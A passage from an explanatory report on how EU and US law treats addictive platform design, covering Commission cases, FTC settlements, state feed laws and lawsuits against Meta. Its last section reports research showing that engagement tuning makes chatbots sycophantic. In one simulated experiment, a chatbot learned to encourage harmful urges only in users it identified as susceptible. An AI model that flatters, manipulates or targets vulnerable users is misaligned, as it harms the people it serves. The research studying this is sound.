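A lawsuit in the Netherlands moved much faster. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, sued Meta under Article 38, which requires a feed that doesn't use profiling. Facebook and Instagram offered one, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the personalized feed when users closed and reopened them. On 2 October 2025, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court held that this breached the Act and that failing to preserve a user's choice was a prohibited dark pattern. The judge ordered Meta to give Dutch users a simple and lasting choice within two weeks or pay €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

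The judge made the order in summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent cases that produces only provisional rulings. Peers notes that EU case law has not yet settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court, so groups elsewhere may not be able to copy the approach. If private parties can enforce it, Article 38 is a promising place to start, because a judge can check in a few minutes whether an app remembers a setting but would need far longer to establish whether TikTok's feed damages mental health.

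### How well enforcement has worked

The table lists the Commission's cases on design and how long each took to reach its latest formal step.

| Case | Opened | Latest step by December 2026 | Time to that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok Lite rewards | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments, 5 August 2024 | 3.5 months |
| X's verification badge | 18 December 2023 | Fine, 5 December 2025 | 23.5 months |
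| TikTok, addictive design | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 February 2026 | 23.5 months |
| Meta, addictive design | 16 May 2024 | Preliminary findings, 10 July 2026 | 26 months |
| TikTok, rabbit holes | 19 February 2024 | Preliminary findings, 6 November 2026 | 32.5 months |

Two of the five cases ended in a binding decision. Only one of those decisions, on TikTok Lite, concerned a feature meant to increase use, and it is the only one of the five cases in which the Commission clearly got such a feature removed. Infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based recommendations remain in place after more than two and a half years of proceedings.

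TikTok Lite was an unusually easy case for the Commission. The programme was new and ran in only two member states, and the Commission could quickly check that TikTok had skipped a required step. TikTok also lost little by giving the programme up, whereas the personalized feed is the core of its business. This suggests that Article 34 works best at launch, before a company depends on a feature, though one case is weak evidence.

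The Commission has imposed larger fines on companies that assessed their risks badly. In July 2026, it fined the marketplace AliExpress €550 million, a record according to ABC News' *EU hits AliExpress with record 550M-euro fine over unsafe and counterfeit goods* (2026). It has also fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million. Both cases concerned illegal or unsafe products, whose harm is much easier to demonstrate than that of a video feed.

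Chapman doubts that fines alone will change how platforms work. Meta takes in about $650 million a day, so it would earn back a fine the size of X's in a few hours. Chapman wants the Commission to set measurable targets for each redesign and have independent monitors check the results. Two online marketplaces provide precedents. AliExpress accepted a monitoring trustee in 2025 as part of its binding commitments. Temu's compliance plan, which the Commission accepted on 26 October 2026, requires the company to use "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures reduce the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). A comparable target for TikTok could be to reduce the time minors spend on the app at night, which the company could measure from its own logs.

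## How has consumer law been used against manipulative design?

Consumer law is older than the Digital Services Act and covers far more companies, including streaming services such as Netflix that don't host user posts. It has also led to much larger payments over manipulative design than the Act has. Nearly all of that money came from companies accused of charging people without proper consent or making it hard for them to stop paying, and few cases have been about the time or attention a product takes from its users.

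### The EU test

The main EU law here is the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which national authorities and courts enforce. Its annex lists practices that are always unfair. A practice that is not on the list may still be unfair if it is misleading or aggressive. A misleading practice deceives people or leaves out information they need. An aggressive practice significantly impairs their freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to put pressure on people.

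A practice that is neither misleading nor aggressive still fails a general test if it falls short of "professional diligence" and materially distorts, or is likely to distort, consumers' economic behaviour. Professional diligence is the skill and care that people may reasonably expect of an honest trader.

A practice outside the annex is prohibited only if it leads the average consumer to make a different "transactional decision", or would probably do so. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of a vulnerable group, such as children, and the trader could have foreseen this, the standard is the average member of that group. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), a position paper from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, reports that the EU's Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive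 biases may impair even an average consumer's decisions.

Authorities can order a company to stop an unfair practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company acted intentionally. When several countries act together on a major cross-border case, the maximum fine must be at least 4 percent of the company's turnover, according to EU Monitor.

### Is scrolling a transactional decision?

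The Directive defines a transactional decision as one about "whether, how and on what terms to purchase", pay for, keep or dispose of a product. Products include services. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this definition broadly in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), where an Italian supermarket had advertised a discounted laptop that a customer could not find in the shop. The Court held that the term covers any decision directly related to whether to buy, including the decision to enter the shop.

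BEUC agrees with the Commission's 2021 guidance that continuing to scroll through Instagram is a transactional decision, even if the user isn't about to buy anything from Instagram, because longer use can bring the company more advertising revenue. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* (2025) argues instead that urging people to stay online longer than they intended does not directly lead to a transactional decision, so the Directive covers addictive design only in part. The guidance does not bind the courts, which will have to settle the point.

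The Directive's wording gives BEUC some support because it includes decisions to keep a product, but keeping an Instagram account is different from watching one more video. BEUC's economic argument is stronger, though on its own it would also cover a newspaper that sells more advertising by printing a gripping serial.

The rest of the general test would probably protect the newspaper. To distort economic behaviour, a practice must "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" as well as change what the consumer does. An authority challenging autoplay would have to show both that it makes people watch more and that it impairs their ability to make an informed decision. The Netflix experiment by Schaffner and colleagues is good evidence that autoplay makes people watch more, but many participants wanted it back, so the study does little to show impairment.

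### The US tests

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to.
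- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, losing money or facing a risk to health can be a substantial injury, and a small loss is enough if it affects many people. Emotional harm usually does not count.

Autoplay would do badly on all three conditions. The evidence that it damages health is thin, Netflix users can switch it off, and many of them like it. Infinite scroll might do slightly better on the second, since many apps offer no way to turn it off. Neither feature is obviously deceptive.

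For subscriptions, the FTC has a more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It applies to online sales in which the seller keeps charging until the customer cancels. The seller must disclose the terms clearly before taking payment details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC does not have to prove injury under ROSCA. It can also seek civil penalties for a first violation, which section 5 alone generally does not allow.

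### Epic Games and Amazon

In its case against Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, the FTC said the game's confusing and inconsistent buttons led players to make accidental purchases with a single press. Epic also let children buy items without a parent's consent, and locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies. Subscription Insider's *FTC Finalizes Order in $520M Settlement with Epic Games* reports that Epic had received more than a million complaints about unauthorised charges.

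The FTC claimed that Epic had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices under section 5, according to the law firm Willkie. The facts suit the unfairness test well because players lost money, could not easily avoid charges they did not know they were making, and gained nothing from the confusing buttons. Epic settled in December 2022 for $245 million in refunds. The FTC's order, made final in March 2023, also bars Epic from using dark patterns to charge people. The FTC sent players more than $72 million in one round of payments.

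The Amazon case was ten times as large. In June 2023, the FTC sued Amazon under section 5 and ROSCA over Prime, its paid membership programme. It alleged that Amazon's interfaces led people to join Prime without realising it, and that Amazon made cancelling complicated to stop them from leaving. Fortune (2025) describes how customers had to get through several pages and sets of options to cancel. In internal documents, Amazon staff called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer".

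Before the trial, the court rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague to apply, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The ruling matters for design law generally because companies often object that they cannot tell in advance what a broad standard requires. The jury trial began on 22 September 2025, and the parties settled on the fourth day.

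Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for customers. The other $1 billion was a civil penalty for the alleged ROSCA violation, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Amazon also had to simplify cancellation and replace a button labelled "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear option to decline Prime. A company spokesman said in PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* that Amazon and its executives "have always followed the law". The $2.5 billion equals about three weeks of Amazon's subscription revenue, which Fortune puts at more than $44 billion a year.

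In July 2022, three years before it settled with the FTC, Amazon agreed with the European Commission and national authorities to let European customers cancel Prime in two clicks. The Norwegian Consumer Council and other groups had complained that Amazon made leaving too hard. Amazon paid no fine. The FTC's case brought refunds and a penalty, but it took more than two years from filing to settlement, and American customers waited longer for an easier way to cancel.

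### The click-to-cancel rule

In October 2024, the FTC adopted a broader rule, known as "click to cancel", to make recurring subscriptions easier to end. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged it. Public Citizen's *FTC restarts rulemaking on subscription practices* recounts that the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck the rule down in July 2025, just before it was due to take effect. The court ruled on procedural grounds, finding that the FTC had skipped a preliminary regulatory analysis that the FTC Act requires, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*.

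The decision brought back the FTC's 1973 rule on "negative options", sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* notes that the old rule covers only prenotification plans, such as a traditional book club that announces its next book and sends it unless the member refuses. Most streaming and app subscriptions don't work that way. The National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Resuscitate Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026) lists the laws and rules that remained for those subscriptions: ROSCA, state laws on automatic renewal, and the FTC's rule on telemarketing.

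The FTC started again on 11 March 2026 with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early request for public comment. The FTC included no draft rule and asked whether it needs a new rule at all, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Comments were due by 13 April. *I'm Not Dead Yet*, by the law firm BCLP, calls the notice only the beginning of a years-long process and points out that the FTC has continued to bring individual cases, including one in 2025 over Uber's subscription service.

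### Cases about attention

It is easier to sue over an unwanted charge than over time spent unwillingly on an app. The charge appears on a bank statement, a court can order the company to refund it, and there is usually a particular screen on which the customer did or did not agree to pay. Someone who spends an evening watching videos without meaning to has no such record of consent, and a court has no obvious way to calculate a refund.

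The clearest exception is Italy, where the national competition authority fined three companies in TikTok's group a total of €10 million in March 2024 for an unfair commercial practice. The case involved the "French scar" challenge, in which teenagers pinched their cheeks to leave a mark like a scar. The authority's *TikTok sanctioned for an unfair commercial practice* faults TikTok for monitoring dangerous content poorly and for using profiling to keep showing such content to users, "stimulating an ever-increasing use of the social network".

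Euroconsumers' *TikTok fined for not adequately protecting minors* (2024), a consumer group's account of the decision, reports the authority's finding that TikTok's recommender system aimed to increase interactions and time spent in order to raise advertising revenue, and that this led to "undue conditioning" of users. This resembles BEUC's argument about scrolling. But the authority also relied on TikTok's failure to control dangerous videos that children were seeing, so the decision does not establish that an equally absorbing feed of harmless videos would be unlawful.

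TikTok disagreed with the fine and told Fortune (2024) that "French scar" content averaged only about 100 searches a day. Searches are a poor measure of the problem because the authority objected to what TikTok recommended.

In the United States, the FTC has used the unfairness test against a default setting that cost players no money. Its second complaint against Epic, mainly about children's privacy, alleged that Fortnite's voice and text chat, which was on by default, exposed children and teenagers to bullying and harassment. Epic agreed to turn the chat off by default for them, and paid a $275 million penalty for the separate privacy allegations. The case shows that the unfairness test can cover non-financial harm, but because the harm was harassment by other players, it doesn't show that the test covers harm from excessive use.

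In October 2023, 33 US states sued Meta, partly under state consumer laws. They alleged that Meta had designed Instagram and Facebook to make young people use them compulsively, and had misled the public about how safe the platforms were. The deception claim is legally simpler because it does not require a court to decide whether infinite scroll is unfair. However, a company could settle such a claim by changing what it says about the product without changing the product itself.

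### Does the EU need a new law?

In 2024, the European Commission published a "Fitness Check", a review of whether three consumer directives, including the one on unfair practices, still worked online. The *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check* (2024) rates the directives' effectiveness as "limited", lists addictive interface design among the common problems, and concludes that the general rules are too broad for companies to translate into design decisions. According to the law firm Wiggin (2024), the Commission also found no specific legislation on addictive design.

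Weak enforcement is another cause, according to the review. National courts and the Court of Justice have decided too few digital cases to make clear what the rules mean, and anyone bringing a test case faces considerable risk and a difficult burden of proof. The Commission estimates that online problems cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, compared with compliance costs of roughly €500 million to €740 million. The €7.9 billion covers problems ranging from subscription traps to unfair contract terms, so it does not measure the cost of addictive design alone.

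The law firm Osborne Clarke argues that authorities can already punish addictive design whenever it distorts a transactional decision, and it prefers better enforcement and clearer guidance to new bans. But the firm reads "transactional decision" narrowly, and on that reading, stricter enforcement of the Directive would do little about people who stay online too long.

In *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, Esposito and Ferreira argue much more boldly that the Directive already prohibits the designs that keep people on social media. They adopt the broad reading, on which using a platform for longer is a transactional decision. They argue that infinite scroll, notifications and personalised feeds exploit the way the brain anticipates rewards. Since everyone's brain does this, such designs are likely to distort the decisions of the average consumer, not just of vulnerable people.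 In their view, the designs are aggressive because a platform uses its power over the interface to pressure users. They do not consider the designs misleading, because explaining them to users would not stop them from working. If a court rejected that classification, the general test would still apply.

The argument's weak point is its evidence. Esposito and Ferreira acknowledge that outsiders have trouble measuring how much these designs change behaviour, so they rely on general research about the brain and online manipulation. They also cite a review in which social media harmed the well-being of about 10 to 15 percent of adolescents, improved it for a similar share, and had little or no effect on most. They concede that nobody has worked out how to apply such findings to the Directive's legal tests. Experiments on single features could supply some of the missing evidence, since the Directive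 requires proof that a design distorted a decision, not that it damaged health.

A company's internal tests would be even better evidence, but the Directive gives courts only a limited power to make traders substantiate their own factual claims. Like Albert and colleagues, BEUC would shift the burden of proof to companies. BEUC would do this once a consumer has presented signs that a design is unlawful. Esposito and Ferreira support this change but believe the Court of Justice's case law currently rules it out. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act Proposal*, adopted on 11 November 2026, would change consumer law to address addictive design directly.

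## What do US state laws on addictive feeds require, and have they held up in court?

New York and California have passed laws that forbid social media companies to show minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent. Courts have so far refused to block California's feed rule, and New York's takes effect on 25 January 2027. Other states have tried daily time limits, warning labels and design codes. But the large payments have come from lawsuits under older, more general laws. The largest is Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay state governments up to $17.1 billion.

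### How the statutes define an addictive feed

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976), both from 2024, define an addictive feed in nearly the same way. A feed is "addictive" if it uses information about the viewer or the viewer's device to recommend, select or prioritize material that users have posted or shared. Search results, private messages and posts from accounts the user follows are exempt. Without a parent's consent, feeds on apps such as TikTok and Instagram would therefore show minors only posts from accounts they follow, as WIND's *New York's ban on addictive social media feeds for kids takes shape* explains.

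Both states regulate a specific feature, personalization, so neither has to prove that a particular feed causes compulsive use. But a platform may keep infinite scroll and autoplay if it does not use personal information to choose the posts. The definition of an addictive feed also depends on material from other users, so it does not fit a private conversation with a chatbot.

The rule would probably reduce use somewhat, as chronological feeds did in the Facebook and Instagram experiment by Guess and colleagues. It may have less effect on a 15-year-old who has used TikTok for years and already follows accounts that the algorithm suggested. Switching off X's algorithm may have had little effect because users there were also already following accounts it had suggested.

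New York's law covers only services that offer an addictive feed as a significant part of what they do, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. The state's final rules, released on 28 July 2026, set the threshold at 20 percent. Global Dating Insights' *New York Finalizes Act to Restrict Addictive Social Feeds for Minors* describes this as a share of the time monthly active users spend on the service, while *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026), by the law firm Crowell, describes it as a share of user interactions.

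### Notifications, age checks and consent

New York also bars platforms from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent. California's law covered the same hours and added school hours, but federal judge Edward Davila blocked its notification limits in December 2024. He objected that other apps could still interrupt children at the times when social media could not. Night-time limits may protect sleep, but they may not reduce total use much. In the *Beyond the Buzz* trial, a week without any notifications did not change screen time.

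Both laws depend on platforms knowing which users are minors. New York will require platforms to check the age of users who say they are adults. PoliticsNY's *Hochul and AG James announce final rules* (2026) lists the accepted methods, which include government ID, an image or video, and cross-checks of an email address and phone number. The rules set standards for accuracy, reliability and privacy but do not mandate a particular technology, according to ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026).

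California currently requires a platform to apply the restrictions only if it has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor, as Project DisCo's *Case Note* explains. This weaker initial standard gives companies a reason not to find out which users are minors. From 2027, platforms will have to assess users' ages.

Parental consent lifts the restrictions in both states. Newsday reported that New York's draft rules required a company to ask the minor for permission before approaching a parent, so a teenager content with a chronological feed could say no. The restrictions stay on if a parent does nothing, so the state laws demand less of parents than the TikTok controls that the European Commission criticised.

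SB 976 adds several default settings for minors that a parent can change, including a one-hour daily limit on the feed, a private account and hidden like counts. State attorneys general enforce both laws, and New York's attorney general can seek up to $5,000 per violation.

### Time limits, warning labels and design codes

Virginia's law, with a start date of 1 January 2026, limits children under 16 to one hour a day on each social media app by default, though a parent can raise or lower the limit. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop the law. A time limit works regardless of what makes an app absorbing, but it treats an hour of talking to friends the same as an hour of watching recommended videos.

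Minnesota's law, with a start date of 1 July 2026, requires platforms to show a mental-health warning whenever someone opens them, and users must acknowledge it to continue. New York has passed a separate warning-label law, which NetChoice challenged on 13 November 2026. NetChoice argues that the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). US courts are more tolerant of compulsory labels that state uncontroversial facts, so the wording matters, because the evidence that particular features damage health is weak and disputed.

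Design codes cover a wider range of online services. Nebraska's, with a start date of 1 January 2026, requires services to give minors and parents tools to limit features that increase use, such as infinite scroll and notifications. Vermont's, due to start on 1 January 2027, comes closer to regulating an effect. It requires companies to avoid designs that foreseeably lead minors to compulsive use, defined as repetitive use that materially disrupts major life activities such as sleeping or learning. This definition partly addresses ITIF's criticism that "compulsive" has no meaning beyond heavy use, since a child can spend hours on an app without losing sleep.

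California passed a design code earlier, in 2022, but NetChoice won an injunction against it. In March 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, reversed much of that injunction. Parts of the code could then take effect, according to *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supports such laws. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026) reports that the court held NetChoice had not shown it was likely to win its challenge to the requirement to estimate children's ages.

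Arkansas has gone furthest towards regulating the effects of a design. One of its laws would prohibit algorithms or design features that could "cause" a user to become addicted to social media, develop an eating disorder, buy drugs or commit suicide. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports that NetChoice was still challenging the law in October. A company can check whether its feed is personalized far more easily than it can predict which feature might cause a user to develop an eating disorder.

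### Is ranking a feed protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control speech, including how people select and arrange what others have written. For example, it protects a newspaper editor's choice of which letters to print. Platforms argue that ranking posts is the same kind of choice.

The Supreme Court answered only part of this question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how platforms could moderate content. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It expressly did not decide whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to user behavior. The Court also made it harder to bring a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole rather than its application to one company. The challenger must examine the law's full range of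 applications and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest.

NetChoice's facial challenge to SB 976 mostly failed. On 9 September 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule on personalized feeds because the evidence did not show how the law would apply across the internet, as Crowell's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* explains. The court also rejected NetChoice's complaint that the term "addictive feed" is vague and pejorative, according to Hunton's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Addictive Social Media Feed Ban*. The court did not decide whether ranking is speech.

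The rulings on other parts of SB 976 depended on how strictly the court examined them. If a law restricts speech because of its content, judges apply strict scrutiny, and the state must use the least restrictive means of reaching a compelling goal. A law that affects speech without singling out its content usually gets intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to satisfy. The table shows how the main provisions have fared in court.

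| SB 976 provision | Result by December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalized feeds | Courts refused to block it in 2025 and 2026 | Too little evidence for a facial challenge; later, a judge found that the feeds were not expressive |
| Private accounts by default | Survived | Passed intermediate scrutiny |
| Hidden like counts by default | Blocked | Restricted content and was not the least restrictive means |
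| Limits on notification hours | Blocked | Covered social media but not other apps |
| Age assurance | Due in 2027 | The challenge came before the state had written its rules |

JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (2025) reports the ruling on private accounts, and Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Largely Upholds California Law Curbing ‘Addictive’ Social Media Feeds* reports the ruling on like counts.

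Meta, Google and TikTok then challenged the law, which let them argue about their own feeds. On 5 August 2026, Judge Davila refused to block the rule for them while the case continues. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Davila agreed moderation can be expressive, since a decision to remove self-harm videos reflects a value judgment. But he called a personalized feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. A platform recommends cat videos because an algorithm predicts that someone will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. Later that month he again refused to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

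This reasoning fits a feed that ranks posts only by predicted viewing. Real feeds are harder to classify because they often combine such predictions with rules that promote or demote certain content. An editor who prints a crime story to sell newspapers still has First Amendment rights, so a company's commercial motive doesn't settle whether its feed is protected. If Davila's distinction survives, a feed's protection will depend partly on what the company designed it to achieve, and the company holds the best evidence of that.

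In September, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and two other organisations argued to the Ninth Circuit that even if the ranking is not Meta's speech, the posts are still other people's speech, which teenagers have a right to receive (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*). California can reply that teenagers may still search for any post or follow its author. That makes the restriction much milder than a ban, but it does not help a teenager who doesn't know what to search for.

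Two other federal appeals courts have upheld broader limits on children's access to social media, at least for now. In June 2026, the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio, whose law requires parental consent before children under 16 can open accounts. Masnick (2026), of the blog Techdirt, complains that the court opened its opinion with horror stories and ignored evidence that the effects on children are mixed. In October, the Eleventh Circuit found Florida's restrictions likely to be constitutional and lifted an injunction against them. Florida bars children under 14 from some platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The law identifies those platforms partly by how long children use them and by features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The court noted that the law was as likely to affect Truth Social as Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Florida Social Media Restrictions Likely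 Constitutional, Court Rules* (2026). These decisions make the milder feed laws look more likely to survive, but they concern who may have an account, so they do not settle whether ranking is speech.

### Suing over design instead of content

People who say that social media harmed them can also sue under existing liability law. Their main obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields platforms from liability for what users post. For example, a parent generally cannot sue Instagram over another user's video that encouraged self-harm.

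Plaintiffs sue over features that Meta built itself, such as infinite scroll and autoplay. They argue that Meta could remove these features without taking down any posts, so the claim does not treat Meta as the publisher of anyone's content. Platforms can answer that design and content are inseparable, since people would not scroll for hours through posts that bored them. In practice, the plaintiffs' lawyers have to prove harm from the design without relying on harm from particular posts.

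The first such case to reach a verdict was in Los Angeles. A 20-year-old woman, identified in court as K.G.M., said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

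ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that defence lawyers repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would do the same. The verdict could influence thousands of similar suits but does not bind the juries that will hear them. The jury had to decide only whether the companies' negligence contributed substantially to one woman's problems, so the verdict does not show that any single feature harms most people.

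### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta under state law, and on 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in civil penalties. The jury found that Meta knew it was harming children's mental health and hid its knowledge of child sexual exploitation on its services. The penalty was based on about 75,000 violations at the maximum of $5,000 each, according to *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars* (rawveg, 2026). New York's feed law has the same maximum per violation, so large penalties are possible there too.

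On 6 August, the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm, including $420 million for treating young people. He compared Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He also rejected the Section 230 defence because the state's claim targeted "platform designs and features, rather than third-party content".

He ordered a more limited redesign than that finding might suggest. It limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, and includes warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and like counts hidden by default. The measures apply only to young people in New Mexico and last five years, according to *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

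Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that other platforms use them too and that restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage. Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, quote the psychologist Sophia Choukas-Bradley, who was disappointed because she considers these features important causes of problematic use. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online, told them that the evidence on each feature will look weaker than the evidence on the combination. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by switching off several features at once. Most experiments so far have changed only one.

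### The settlement with the states

A larger group of states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, and the trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled eight days later with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the deal the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements. Even the full amount is less than four weeks of Meta's revenue, based on Chapman's figure of $650 million a day.

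The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes Meta must make for users under 18. By default, they get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also silence notifications overnight and during school hours, hide like counts from minors, and accept an independent auditor. Meta agreed to hide like counts even though the Ninth Circuit had blocked California from requiring a milder version by statute.

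These time limits should work better than tools that teenagers can dismiss, but they cover only Facebook and Instagram, so a teenager who reaches the limit can open TikTok. The settlement partly addresses this by tightening Meta's terms if its rivals accept similar ones. The daily limit would then fall to one hour, and the night block would run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. This provision also reduces the competitive disadvantage that worried Biedscheid.

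The settlement is weaker on the features at the centre of the lawsuits. Meta must offer minors a feed without personalization and prompt them to turn off autoplay and personalized recommendations, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta*. Autoplay stays on if a teenager ignores the prompt, whereas the European Commission wants Meta to turn it off by default. Meta will also provide data from consenting users to a new research foundation, CyberInsider reports. If the data include which settings teenagers chose and how their use changed, outside researchers could finally test how these features affect the age group most of the laws are meant to protect.

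## How does tuning for engagement change what a chatbot says?

Companies can get people to chat for longer or come back more often by tuning a chatbot on records of what its users do. How the replies change depends on which behaviour the company rewards. Tuning has made chatbots more cheerful, more flattering and, in an experiment with simulated users, manipulative. It has also made one chatbot ask fewer follow-up questions and say goodbye too soon.

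### How the tuning works

Reinforcement learning trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. The scores can come from a reward model, a program trained on records of what users did, such as clicking thumbs-up, sending another message or returning the next day. It uses the conversation to predict how likely a reply is to lead to that behavior. A company can also use a reward model without retraining the chatbot, by generating several replies to each message and showing the user only the highest-scoring one.

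*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also went on longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or sentience. Flirting may not cause the extra length, since people who have settled in for a long talk may flirt more. But a reward model trained on conversation length would probably give flirtatious replies a high score either way, because it learns from correlations.

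*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training on people's preferences makes a chatbot agree with users' mistakes more often. In the paper's idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is how hard the company trains towards high scores. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

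Suppose that before training, a chatbot agrees with a user's mistake 20 percent of the time, and the multiplier is twice as large for agreeing replies as for corrections. After training, the chatbot agrees 33 percent of the time. If the company doubles β, the multiplier becomes four times as large for agreeing replies, and the chatbot agrees half the time. A chatbot that never agreed with the mistake before training would not start, because zero times any multiplier is still zero.

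Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several replies, sycophantic agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

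They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. They did not test this, but users who press a thumbs-up button are rating replies to their own prompts.

### Early experiments on Chai and on simulated users

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tuned the chatbot behind Chai, a companion app. They considered engagement and entertainment the critical property to optimize in a social chatbot. They trained a reward model on millions of the app's conversations. In most of the tests, the app generated four replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

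This lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent. The researchers also ran a 30-day test comparing three reward models with a version of the app that had none. All the figures are relative increases.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
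| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the methods Irvine and colleagues tested, rewarding replies that kept the conversation going lengthened conversations the most but was the least effective at bringing people back a month later. They did not analyse how the replies changed, so we can't tell whether people returned because the characters had become more enjoyable to talk to or clingier.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did examine a chatbot's replies in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, but their users were simulated. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They used other language models to play the users and rate the chatbot's replies, and repeatedly retrained it on those ratings.

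In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and rated it highly if it encouraged those urges. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot began to encourage them. When the researchers made only 2 percent of users respond well to encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise these users from background notes and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The notes described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such descriptions.

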